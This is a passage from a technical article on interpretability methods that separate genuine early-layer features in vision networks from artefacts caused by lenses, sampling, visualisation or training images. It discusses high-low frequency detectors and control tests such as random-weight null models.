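A stronger comparison comes from removing the colour cue. They subtracted from every pixel's colour c its component along the green–magenta axis a = (−1, 2, −1):

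new colour = c − a(a · c)/6.

Pure green, (0, 1, 0), becomes the grey (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and magenta, (1, 0, 1), becomes a lighter grey. The error on the best tenth rose to 0.321, and most of the advantage over guessing the centre disappeared, which supports the explanation. The remaining advantage could come from the selection of photographs, from other lens effects, or from the content, since sky is usually at the top.

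Their other remedy was to keep one colour channel, chosen at random for each patch, and replace the other two with noise. It worked about as well. On an object-detection task, the network trained with channel dropping reached an average precision of 46.3 per cent, and the network trained with the first remedy reached 45.7 per cent. Doersch and colleagues give no detection score for a network trained without a remedy, so we can't tell how much the shortcut harmed that network's other features.

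The subtraction also would not show which first-layer colour filters came from the lens, because it removes real contrasts too, such as pink flowers against green leaves. The training images can then no longer shape a filter's green–magenta component. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) describes a gentler method that separates brightness from colour and blurs only the colour. This fades narrow fringes and fine colour detail in the scene, but mostly preserves broad colour contrasts.

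### Do the traces reach the network's output?

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 trained encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for use in other tasks. They compressed each ImageNet photograph at one of six JPEG settings and trained a linear classifier to identify the setting from the encoder's output. Chance accuracy was about 17 per cent, but the classifier exceeded 80 per cent with some encoders trained to match pictures with captions. The amount of sharpening and resizing was also easy to recover. The type of interpolation was harder, though accuracy with the best encoders was still well above chance.

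A trace can be present in a network's output without affecting how the network compares scenes. To test for an effect, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 subjects with both a modern smartphone and an older digital camera, then used each encoder to find the photograph of the same subject from the other kind of camera. Encoders did worse when the incorrect candidates came from the same kind of camera as the original photograph, because the camera's traces made the outputs for different scenes more similar. One encoder's accuracy was nearly perfect otherwise but fell below 85 per cent in this condition.

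These results establish that the first layers pass on traces of the camera and the file, but not that any first-layer filter specialises in them, since ordinary edge and colour filters could pass on the same information. Randomly altering the training images can reduce the problem. When Ramos and colleagues did this with a caption-matching network, its output contained less information about how images had been processed than when they trained it without the alterations.

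### Filtering photographs before learning from them

Before convolutional networks became common, researchers learned filters from photographs with sparse coding and independent component analysis. Sparse coding describes each patch as a sum of a few patterns, while independent component analysis looks for patterns that vary as independently as possible. Both methods produce Gabor-like filters. Researchers usually alter the photographs before applying either method, partly because of the pixel grid.

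Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, give the power (squared strength) of the waves in a photograph as A/|w|^(2 − η), where w is the frequency and η is small. A method that minimises squared error would therefore concentrate on coarse patterns. Whitening corrects this by multiplying each wave by its frequency, but it also amplifies noise. Noise that was equally strong at all frequencies would become eight times as strong at 0.40 cycles per pixel as at 0.05.

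The pixel grid also introduces a bias. The highest possible frequency is 0.5 cycles per pixel along a row or column, but √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71, along a diagonal. A method that learns from the whole spectrum can therefore form finer stripes on the diagonal than in other directions, regardless of what the photographs show.

Bruno Olshausen and David Field dealt with both problems in their 1996 work on sparse coding. They multiplied each wave by

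f · exp(−(f/f₀)⁴),

with f₀ at 200 cycles per picture in photographs 512 pixels wide, or 0.39 cycles per pixel. The first factor whitens the picture and the second is a low-pass filter. The product peaks at 0.28 cycles per pixel, falls to about 16 per cent of the peak at 0.5 and is almost zero at the diagonal limit.

This choice leaves the method little to learn from above about 0.5 cycles per pixel. It treats all directions alike, so it can't create a preference for one orientation, but it can remove a diagonal preference that comes from the grid. In independent component analysis, researchers often get a similar effect by discarding the weakest principal components, which in photographs are mostly the finest patterns.

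Convolutional networks usually train without this low-pass step. Chowers and Weiss's formula shows that long training can still have an effect like whitening, and so bring out any noise and grid effects at the highest frequencies. A network's first layer may therefore differ from the older filters because of how the images were prepared rather than because of the learning method.

### Is reliance on fine texture an artefact?

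A unit that responds to the texture of fur, bark or brickwork represents something in the scene, so a network that relies on texture isn't necessarily relying on image artefacts. But artefacts are often fine patterns too, so they may more easily mislead a network that depends on fine detail.

Jo and Bengio tested this dependence by removing frequencies from CIFAR-10 images. One version kept only frequencies up to about 0.34 cycles per pixel, and another removed a tenth of all frequencies at random. They judged that people could still recognise the objects easily. The table gives error rates for a 200-layer residual network.

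| Training pictures | Tested on originals | Tested without fine detail | Tested with random frequencies missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Without fine detail | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Random frequencies missing | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

A network trained on images without fine detail did almost as well on the originals as the ordinary network, so the task hardly requires fine detail. But the ordinary network did much worse on images without it. Jo and Bengio concluded that networks tend to learn surface statistics instead of abstract concepts. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because cutting off the spectrum sharply also adds faint ripples around edges, which may have reduced the ordinary network's accuracy as much as the missing detail did.

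A year later, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made the claim about texture explicit in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make 1,280 pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. The figure was 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16.

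Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. Its share of shape answers rose to 81 per cent. The preference for texture therefore depends on the training pictures and is not fixed by the network's design. Local patterns are also useful for classifying ordinary ImageNet photographs. A network that could only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels included the right category in its top five guesses for 70.0 per cent of these photographs. When trained on repainted photographs, it did so for only 10.0 per cent of them.

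Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this reading in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the borrowed textures also carried colour and pieces of outline, and covered the background as well as the object, so texture filled more of the picture. People answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have encouraged them to choose the shape.

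Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs in 16 categories and tested 20 people on the same pictures. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid mainly disrupts the overall outline, while a 6 × 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up parts of the object. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures.

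| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| Transformer trained with captions (CLIP) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

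Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture. The two ResNet-50s have the same design, so training accounts for much of the difference between them. But Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that modern training, which often hides or rearranges parts of pictures, may have prepared some networks for the shuffled pictures.

The comparison between shape and texture is uncertain because the treatments were not equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the 6 × 6 shuffle left 18 per cent of the shape information, while a bilateral filter nearly the same as the one tested left 52 per cent of the texture. The basic ResNet-50 might have lost much more accuracy if the filter had removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape. In a second experiment, they varied the strength of the treatments on five collections of ordinary photographs, and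 smoothing again did little harm. However, a bilateral filter preserves strong edges, so it may leave a high-contrast texture such as zebra stripes largely intact. The shuffle also adds straight borders between the pieces, like a coarse JPEG lattice, and these may themselves mislead a network.

Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a picture full of bottles can count as texture. Burgert and colleagues would count the many small bottle outlines in that picture as local shape. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that depends heavily on patterns a few dozen pixels wide. Neither can be used to classify a first-layer unit as detecting texture or local shape, because a filter 7 or 11 pixels wide can contribute to both.

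Whether texture is a distraction also depends on what the images show. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture than those trained on ordinary photographs. Fields and housing estates differ mainly in their repeated patterns, so texture is part of what a network should learn for that task.

### Gel, rulers and dead pixels

A network can learn a feature that responds reliably to something other than the subject of the images. *Visualizing Convolutional Neural Networks to Improve Decision Support for Skin Lesion Classification* (Van Molle, De Strooper et al., 2018) describes a network with eight convolutional layers, trained to separate benign from malignant skin lesions using 12,838 close-up photographs. The researchers overlaid each unit's feature map on the pictures and looked for patterns. Some units responded to the borders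 of lesions or to dark areas inside them, which dermatologists also examine. Others responded to hair, reflections, the gel that doctors spread on the skin, or rulers beside the lesion.

These units were probably not in early layers. Van Molle and colleagues found the last two convolutional layers the most informative and place the hair unit in the last one, but they do not give the layer of the gel and ruler units. If the pooling windows are two pixels wide, a unit in the last layer covers 68 × 68 pixels, enough to include several marks on a ruler. A first-layer unit covers only 3 × 3 pixels and could respond to at most a short piece of one mark.

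Gel and rulers are in front of the camera, so a unit that detects rulers represents something in the scene, though not the lesion. If doctors photograph suspicious lesions with a ruler more often than harmless ones, the network could use the ruler to predict cancer. Van Molle and colleagues warned of this risk but did not test whether these units affected the diagnosis. Adding a ruler to photographs of harmless lesions, and removing it from other photographs, would show whether the prediction changes.

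A clearer example of a camera fault comes from astronomy. In *Rotation-invariant convolutional neural networks for galaxy morphology prediction*, Dieleman, Willett and Dambre (2015) trained a network to predict how volunteers would describe pictures of galaxies. One unit in the last hidden layer responded to black lines across the centre of the picture, caused by dead pixels in the telescope's camera. Volunteers tended to call these galaxies "disturbed", most likely because the button for that answer seemed to show a similar black line.

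Dieleman and colleagues describe the 32 filters in this network's first layer as responding to colours, edges and textures, with many of the edge filters apparently suited to curves. They do not report a first-layer filter for dead pixels. Later layers could have built the line detector from ordinary edge responses, so an image artefact can produce a specialised late unit without obviously changing the first layer. The line detector was also useful for the task, because the network had to predict the volunteers' answers, including their mistakes.

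## How were high-low frequency detectors shown to be more than a texture artefact?

Fifteen units in InceptionV1's fourth layer seem to respond when one side of their receptive field contains fine texture and the other side is smooth. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) came across them while surveying the network's early layers and had not expected such a feature. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, they examined the units using optimised images, photographs, synthetic patterns and an analysis of the weights.

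Several of the artefacts described so far could produce a high-low frequency detector, or the appearance of one. By the fourth layer, InceptionV1 has subsampled the picture by a factor of eight in each direction, so some fine texture reaches these units only in aliased form. Gradient ascent tends to fill images with fine noise and grids, so the textured half of a visualisation could come from the method. In photographs, the smooth half is often a detailed background that the lens blurred, so even a perfectly reliable response might be to an effect of the camera.

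### Optimised images and photographs

The feature visualisations of these units all show a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. Schubert and colleagues then added a diversity term, as Cadena and colleagues had done for VGG-19. The details varied, but every image kept the contrast between fine and coarse. This made them reasonably confident that the units are not sensitive to other patterns. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the search only looks for images that excite the unit strongly and could miss a second, weaker response.

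In the visualisations, the high-frequency side contains only greens and magentas. Schubert and colleagues suggest that the earlier units that detect fine texture also respond slightly to bright versions of those colours. Lens fringes and traces left by the Bayer mosaic are also green and magenta, but the article doesn't discuss whether the preference comes from flaws in the training photographs.

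The photographs that most strongly activated one of the units, number 136, include the latticework of a microphone, the feathers on a hummingbird's head and the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick, each in focus against a blurred background. Others show an MP3 player's brushed metal next to its shiny screen, and the text of a watermark. In these two, the change in texture doesn't mark the edge of an object, so Schubert and colleagues distinguish these units from boundary detectors. The watermark is an image artefact, not part of the photographed scene, but a unit that responds to any fine texture next to a smooth area will respond to it too.

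These are only the strongest examples. Unlike the companion study *Curve Detectors*, the article shows no photographs that excite the units more weakly.

### Synthetic stimuli

Photographs and visualisations don't establish which property of a picture the detectors respond to, so Schubert and colleagues also made artificial test pictures, each split into a half with fine waves and a half with coarse ones. They rotated these pictures through a full circle and varied the ratio between the two frequencies.

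Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen units covered all 360 degrees. The full circle is needed because rotating a picture by 180 degrees swaps its fine and coarse sides. These results are the strongest evidence that the units respond to a boundary between fine and coarse patterns. No optimiser made the pictures, and they contain no birds, microphones or blurred backgrounds, so neither the visualisation method nor the subject of the photographs can explain the responses.

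### Two groups of earlier units

The weights show how the network computes the response. Schubert and colleagues considered two ways a unit could come to prefer one direction. It could collect responses from earlier units that already detect a contrast in that direction, or arrange the responses of earlier units that have no preferred direction.

Most of the third-layer units strongly connected to unit 110, the first detector examined, fell into two sets. One set excited unit 110 from the left and inhibited it from the right, and the other did the opposite. The other detectors used the same two sets, arranged at different angles. One set seemed to detect fine textures and the other coarse ones.

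To check this, Schubert and colleagues used a one-sided non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of weights by a few simpler parts. For detector d it can be written as

W_d[i, p] ≈ h[i] · H_d[p] + l[i] · L_d[p],

where W_d[i, p] is the weight from earlier unit i at position p. The lists h and l give each earlier unit's share in the two groups, and they are the same for all the detectors. The maps H_d and L_d give the spatial arrangement for one detector. The method is one-sided because the shares can't be negative but the maps can.

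Suppose a detector has only three positions in a row, with H = (1, 0, −1) and L = (−1, 0, 1). With fine texture on the left and a smooth area on the right, the high-frequency group responds with 5 on the left and the low-frequency group with 5 on the right, so the detector's sum is 5 + 5 = 10. If fine texture covers the whole field, the sum is 5 − 5 = 0. Swapping the sides gives −10, which the ReLU turns into 0, so another unit has to detect that arrangement. This is the same calculation as for the edge filter with rows of −1, 0, +1, except that the detector compares texture instead of brightness. Schubert and colleagues noticed that the real weights resemble the Sobel filter, a classic edge detector.

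A factorisation into two parts always returns two parts, so the result alone doesn't prove that the groups are meaningful. Schubert and colleagues therefore tested the network on images that each contained a single frequency, and measured each group's combined response. One group responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, and both mostly ignored orientation. This supports the second explanation, in which the direction comes from how the groups are arranged.

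One earlier unit, 181, was a possible exception because it already detects a contrast between textures. If a detector used that contrast directly, its weights from unit 181 should form a positive stripe down the middle. Instead, the weights followed the pattern of the high-frequency group.

InceptionV1's design may have made the two groups look cleaner. Between these layers, a 1 × 1 convolution reduces the responses to a small number of maps and a 3 × 3 convolution then arranges them in space, which is close to what the factorisation assumes. However, Schubert and colleagues found similar groups in networks without this bottleneck.

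The waves in the test pictures ranged from one to ten cycles across the picture. If the picture was 224 pixels wide, the usual size for this network, the finest stripes were about 22 pixels apart, or 0.045 cycles per pixel. The third layer has one position for every four pixels, so it can represent frequencies up to 0.125 cycles per pixel without aliasing. At that picture width, then, the two groups can tell frequencies apart without aliasing. But the curves don't cover textures fine enough to alias, and the feathers and latticework in the photographs may well be that fine.

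### What the next layer does with them

In the fifth layer, the detectors contribute mainly to units that detect the boundaries of objects. Schubert and colleagues ranked the fifth-layer units by the overall size of their weights from all the high-low detectors, and eight of the top twenty help to detect boundaries. The article doesn't give the share of boundary detectors in the whole layer, so readers can't judge how unusual this result is.

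The way later units use high-low frequency detectors is more convincing evidence than the number of units that use them. Unit 345 detects vertical boundaries by combining high-low detectors with detectors for edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. Its positive weights from the vertical high-low detectors lie along a vertical line and are similar whichever side is textured. This makes sense for a boundary detector, since an object can be on either side. Other units have negative weights from the high-low detectors where an object should continue without a break.

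The next layer seems to use these units to detect object boundaries, which also partly answers the worry about lens blur. How much a lens blurs something depends on its distance, so a change from sharp to blurred often marks where a near object ends and a distant background begins. The blur comes from the camera, but unlike a JPEG lattice, it carries information about the scene. The evidence that the next layer uses this information consists only of weights. Schubert and colleagues don't report setting the fifteen units to zero and checking whether the boundary detectors then miss out-of-focus backgrounds.

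### The same units in other networks

Schubert and colleagues found similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. The detectors are 29 per cent of the way through the layers in AlexNet and ResNetV2-50, and 33 per cent in the two Inception networks. In each network, their orientations together covered the full circle. The factorisation also produced a high-frequency and a low-frequency group in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. An AlexNet trained on photographs of places also had a few candidates.

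High-low frequency detectors recur across these networks, so they are very unlikely to be an accident of one training run. They could still have a cause that all the networks share. The networks' standard designs subsample before the layers in question, and all of them were trained on photographs, many of which have blurred backgrounds.

A separate study, *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity* (Entezari and Bair, 2019), had already found such units in AlexNet using a different method. Entezari and Bair wanted to know what kinds of feature might explain why some neurons in a macaque's visual cortex prefer blurred shapes. They showed AlexNet 362 simple shapes at seven levels of blur and looked for units that responded most at an intermediate level. In the second layer, 28 of the 256 units met their looser criterion and seven met the stricter one.

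One of those seven, unit 41, responded most strongly to patches with a blurred or blank area at the lower left and fine texture at the upper right, and the patches that suppressed it most had the opposite arrangement. Entezari and Bair realised that their shapes were poorly suited to finding such units, because blurring a whole shape raises the response on one side and lowers it on the other. They then inspected the photographs that most excited and most suppressed each of the 256 units, and judged that 36 units, or 14 per cent, were mainly selective for boundaries between sharp and blurred areas, and another 16 partly so.

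The count is rough because Entezari and Bair classified the units by eye, partly from deconvnet projections, which can add patterns. They note that brightness may also affect unit 41, and one of their example units responds most strongly to small red objects on a plain whitish field, which is a broader category than a change in frequency. The study also does not add a network without early subsampling.

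### Texture boundaries in the mouse brain

Finding a similar feature in an animal would be useful evidence, because brains have no strided convolutions. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026, first posted in 2023), Ding, Tran and colleagues report something close to this. They showed mice 5,100 ImageNet photographs, recorded the responses of thousands of neurons and trained a convolutional network to predict them. They then extended Cadena and colleagues' diverse visualisation method to make 20 different images for each neuron, each predicted to produce at least 85 per cent of the neuron's strongest response.

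Many neurons had a receptive field with two parts. One part responded to a texture however the texture was shifted, while the other needed a fixed pattern. In about three-quarters of the neurons, the shift-tolerant part preferred higher frequencies than the other part.

Ding and colleagues tested the division by showing new images to the same neurons in live mice. Images built from a fixed part and a shifting texture produced 86 per cent of the response to the original diverse images, compared with only 31 per cent for images with a shifting texture everywhere. In an earlier version of the study, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), letting the texture shift independently in both parts reduced the predicted response to 69 per cent of that for the two-part images, so one part of the preferred pattern does seem to be fixed.

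The evidence that these neurons detect changes in frequency is less direct. Ding and colleagues took photographs of birds, replaced the bird and the background with gratings, and ran the pictures through the predictive network. For 99.1 per cent of the neurons, the picture with the strongest predicted response contained a boundary. The two sides differed only in frequency for 39.2 per cent of the neurons, only in orientation for 21.6 per cent and in both for 38.3 per cent. Most simulated cells of the classic types preferred a single grating, so the procedure doesn't make every cell look like a boundary detector. But the mice never saw these pictures, and the convolutional network that predicted their neurons' preferences learned from photographs, so it may be less accurate for gratings.

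Ding and colleagues describe the high-low frequency detectors as a close parallel to the neurons, but they did not compare the two. They may differ in that the neurons require a particular pattern on their smooth side, whereas the high-low units seem to accept low frequencies in general. Applying the two-part analysis to the fifteen InceptionV1 units would show whether the resemblance holds, without further animal experiments.

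### Tests that are still missing

Schubert and colleagues do not report testing the detectors on pictures shifted by one pixel or with fine detail filtered out beforehand, or comparing them with units in an untrained network. The comparison with an untrained network is probably the least urgent, because random weights are unlikely to arrange the same two groups of earlier units at a series of angles covering the full circle. It would still be useful to know how many units in a fourth layer with random weights pass the synthetic test by chance, because the survey picked these fifteen units out of 256.

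Aliasing is the larger gap in the evidence. A grating at 0.45 cycles per pixel appears in InceptionV1's first-layer maps at 0.05, so a picture with 0.45 on one side and 0.05 on the other would be a hard test. If the network confuses the two, a high-low detector should hardly respond, even though the picture contains the contrast it supposedly detects. If the detector responds normally, later layers must be recovering the true frequency from which first-layer units respond. Shifting the picture by one pixel would be a further test. The false stripes created by aliasing would move nine pixels in the opposite direction, but a texture-contrast detector's response should barely change.

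Filtering the aliased frequencies out of the images first would show whether the units need them. The two groups' tuning curves may already answer this for coarse textures, but it is impossible to tell without knowing the size of the test images. Training a network without early subsampling would be a more general test, since none of the networks compared so far can show whether the detectors form without it.

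Testing the role of lens blur requires changing the training images. Schubert and colleagues accept that one could imagine a synthetic dataset in which high-low frequency detectors never arise. Researchers could render the same scenes twice, then train one network on versions with everything in focus and another on versions with blurred backgrounds. If the detectors formed only in the second network, they would depend on lens blur, even though they help the network find real objects.

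## Which controls separate an artefact from a learned feature?

The tests missing for the high-low frequency detectors would be useful for almost any early unit. A researcher who suspects that a feature is spurious could follow these steps, which leave most of the retraining until last:

1. Write down the claim: which pattern the unit is supposed to detect, how far apart its parts are in pixels, and whether the claim concerns the response, its origin or the scene.
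2. Show the trained network blank pictures, noise and gratings, and move the pictures one pixel at a time.
3. Remove fine detail from photographs and measure the response again.
4. Repeat the whole analysis on networks that should lack the feature.
5. Remove or replace the unit and measure what changes in later layers.
6. Retrain the network with one thing changed, such as the stride or the processing of the photographs.

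The table shows which source of error each test can detect. "Partly" means that the test helps only in combination with another one.

| Test | Sampling artefact | Visualisation artefact | Training residue | Labelling artefact | Image artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and noise pictures | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Grid offsets and one-pixel shifts | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Grating sweep | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | – |
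| Low-pass filter on the picture | Partly | – | – | Partly | Partly |
| Random weights | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Shuffled labels | – | Partly | – | Partly | – |
| New random starts | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Removing or replacing the unit | – | – | Partly | – | – |
| Retraining with another stride or picture size | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Same scenes, processed differently | – | – | – | – | Yes |

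The last row covers tests described earlier, such as compressing one scene at several strengths.

### Blank and nearly blank pictures

If the input image has no content, any structure in a feature map must come from the network, as with the lines that padding produced in DeepLab-V3. Alsallakh and colleagues also recommend two other inputs. The first is random noise, because averaging the feature maps of many noise images makes systematic lines stand out. The second is a constant image with a single stimulus added. In DeepLab-V3, one such stimulus produced nine separate active areas in a late layer, which could be mistaken for responses to nine different things if only the feature map were seen. The distance between these areas equalled the layer's dilation, which is the spacing between the input positions its filter combines.

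A blank image can't reveal aliasing because it contains no fine pattern to alias. A clean result with this test therefore rules out only one kind of sampling artefact.

### Sixteen versions of the same feature map

A layer with a stride of four keeps one response in sixteen, and which one it keeps depends on how the image lines up with the sampling grid. A researcher can compute the layer at a stride of one, as Ribeiro and Schön did to measure aliasing, then split the result into the sixteen possible maps and run each through the later layers. The image and the weights stay the same, so any difference between the outputs comes from the sampling.

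Gratings at 0.05 and 0.30 cycles per pixel can give identical maps at one grid offset but different maps at others. As the grid shifts by 0, 1, 2 and 3 pixels, the first output changes smoothly for the 0.05 grating (1, 0.95, 0.81, 0.59) but jumps for the 0.30 grating (1, −0.31, −0.81, 0.81). Such jumps in a map that seems to show broad stripes are a sign of aliasing.

A unit can detect a real feature and still respond differently when the image shifts. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, give the example of a unit that fires only when some part of an object is exactly at the centre of its receptive field. At a stride of two, the unit fires when the part is on an even pixel but not when it is on an odd one. The unit detects a real part, but the layer samples its response too sparsely. Azulay and Weiss call a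 detector "shiftable" if its response at every pixel can be interpolated from the responses that the layer keeps. They prove that the sum of a shiftable map stays the same when the image moves. A sum that varies between offsets therefore shows that the map isn't shiftable, but it doesn't show that the feature is spurious.

Moving the picture by one pixel is a simpler version of the test and needs no changes to the network. But the result depends heavily on how the picture moves. When Azulay and Weiss shifted a crop within a larger photograph, one version of ResNet-50 changed its top prediction 6.1 per cent of the time. When they shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it there, the prediction changed 20 per cent of the time. The first method lets new pixels in at the border, while the second adds an artificial edge and makes the object smaller.

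Shifting the image by exactly the stride checks the test itself. At a stride of four, a four-pixel shift should move the first layer's feature map by one position and change nothing else, except near the border. Any other change means the test contains an error.

Showing that a layer is stable under small shifts also doesn't rule out artefacts in its individual units. Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on the responses of intermediate layers, and a one-pixel shift changed the predictions from early layers less than 5 per cent of the time. Those classifiers used the whole layer, so individual units could have been much less stable.

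### Testing a supposed detector of broad stripes

Suppose the first layer has a stride of four, and a second-layer unit has weights that match stripes five outputs apart, so someone has labelled the unit a detector of stripes 20 pixels apart. To test the label, a researcher can show the network gratings at constant contrast, raising the frequency in small steps from 0 to 0.5 cycles per pixel. At each frequency, the researcher averages the unit's response over several starting positions of the stripes.

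As worked out earlier, four of these gratings appear at 0.05 after subsampling. They differ in other ways:

| Grating (cycles per pixel) | First-layer filter that passes it | Movement of the stripes in the map when the picture moves one pixel right | Survives a low-pass filter cutting at 0.125? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Broad, with little fine detail | 1 pixel right | Yes |
| 0.20 | Stripes about 5 pixels apart | 4 pixels left | No |
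| 0.30 | Stripes about 3.3 pixels apart | 6 pixels right | No |
| 0.45 | Stripes about 2.2 pixels apart | 9 pixels left | No |

If the first layer passed all frequencies equally, the unit's tuning curve would have four equal peaks. Real first layers are more selective. Each striped filter that Leterme and colleagues studied passes mainly one band of frequencies.

The peaks therefore depend on which first-layer maps the second-layer unit uses. If it uses only maps from broad filters, the main peak will be at 0.05 and the label is right. If it uses only maps from filters tuned to 0.30, the main peak will be at 0.30, and the unit detects fine stripes and has the wrong label. If it uses both kinds with similar weights, peaks will appear at both 0.05 and 0.30, and the unit's response won't distinguish broad stripes from fine ones.

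The ReLU adds extra waves, and some of them also end up at 0.05 cycles per pixel after subsampling, which adds smaller peaks to the tuning curve. With an unselective first layer, these peaks would appear at input frequencies of 0.025, 0.10, 0.15, 0.225, 0.275, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.475 cycles per pixel, each about two-fifths as high as a main peak. A genuine broad-stripe detector that uses only frequencies below 0.125 can still have small peaks at 0.025 and 0.10, so those two peaks don't mean that its label is wrong.

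The grating sweep can't establish what drives the unit in photographs, which contain many frequencies at once. A unit might respond weakly to every grating on its own but strongly to two of them crossed.

### Removing fine detail from photographs

To test whether a unit responds to broad structure or fine detail in a photograph, the researcher can apply a low-pass filter that cuts at 0.125 cycles per pixel before showing the photograph to the network. Of the four gratings in the table, this filter keeps only the one at 0.05. Suppose the unit's response to a photograph of a fence is 10. If the response is still 9 after filtering, broad structure produced most of it. If it falls to 1, most of it came from fine detail and the label "broad stripes" is wrong.

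The filter also removes genuine fine detail, so the response of a unit that correctly detects a fine weave would fall to 1 as well. A drop in the response is therefore not evidence of aliasing by itself, but the other tests can help interpret it. If the tuning curve has a single peak at 0.30, and the response to the unfiltered photograph is similar at all sixteen grid offsets, the unit probably detects a real fine texture. If the curve has peaks at both 0.05 and 0.30, the unit does not distinguish the two frequencies. The researcher can also remove only the band from 0.28 to 0.32 cycles per pixel. If this lowers the response as much as the full filter did, the rest of the fine detail contributes little to the response.

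The filter can also miss some aliasing. Azulay and Weiss note that blurring the input would be enough only if the network were linear, and the ReLU makes it nonlinear.

### Comparing trained networks with random ones

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it is the most obvious null model. The best-known use of this comparison tested saliency maps, which mark the pixels that mattered most to a network's decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the weights of a trained Inception v3 with random ones, starting at the output and working down to the first layer. A separate test randomised one layer at a time.

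A map that explains what the network has learned should change when the weights do. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the weights were randomised, but maps from Guided BackProp, a method based on the deconvnet, hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an ordinary edge detector, which involves no training.

The experiment also showed that judging such maps by eye is unreliable. Some methods multiply the gradient by the picture, and the outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers. These maps still correlated with the originals when the signs of the values were ignored, but with the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

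*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a saliency method passes the sanity check depends on the pictures. In its tasks, each picture contained more than one object, but only one determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided BackProp both highlighted the right object, and they passed the check because their maps looked different from those of a random network. The check is most informative when the researcher already knows what the map should highlight.

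One control for an early unit is to repeat the entire analysis, including the step that selects which units to report, on untrained networks with the same architecture and random weights, using the same images, software and thresholds. If the untrained networks produce the feature just as often, its presence is no evidence of learning. If they produce it less often, training probably produced it, but the network may have learned it from artefacts in the training images, such as JPEG blocking or colour fringes from lenses.

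### How many random networks are enough?

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and that researchers should compare their findings with explicit null models. If B is the number of random networks, it calculates

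p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. For example, suppose 15 of the 256 units in a layer pass a test for texture boundaries, and fewer than 15 pass in each of the 20 random networks. Then p is about 0.048 for the layer as a whole. Testing each unit separately, with a Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons, would take at least 5,119 random networks to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

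The paper's experiments show why random guessing is too easy a standard. A simple classifier using any layer of BERT, a language model, predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomly reset copies of the model. The copies still received real reviews, and some of the information survived the random layers.

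*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests other null models besides random weights. Resetting a single block tests whether that block matters. A partly trained network can show when a feature appears during training, and a rotated basis, like the one used with Network Dissection, tests whether individual units are special.

### How far do results from language models apply?

The largest recent comparisons with random networks use language models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights. Another language model then described each feature and used the description to predict where the feature was active. For the largest Pythia model, the predictions were about as accurate for the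 random copies as for the trained model. A control whose input was noise scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest model.

A different measure did separate the trained models from the random copies. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads. Features became less tied to single tokens in later layers of the trained models, but mostly stayed tied to one or a few in the random copies. Random copies that kept the average and spread of each trained weight table were more similar to the trained model than its actual starting weights were, so a fair null model should match the scale of the trained weights.

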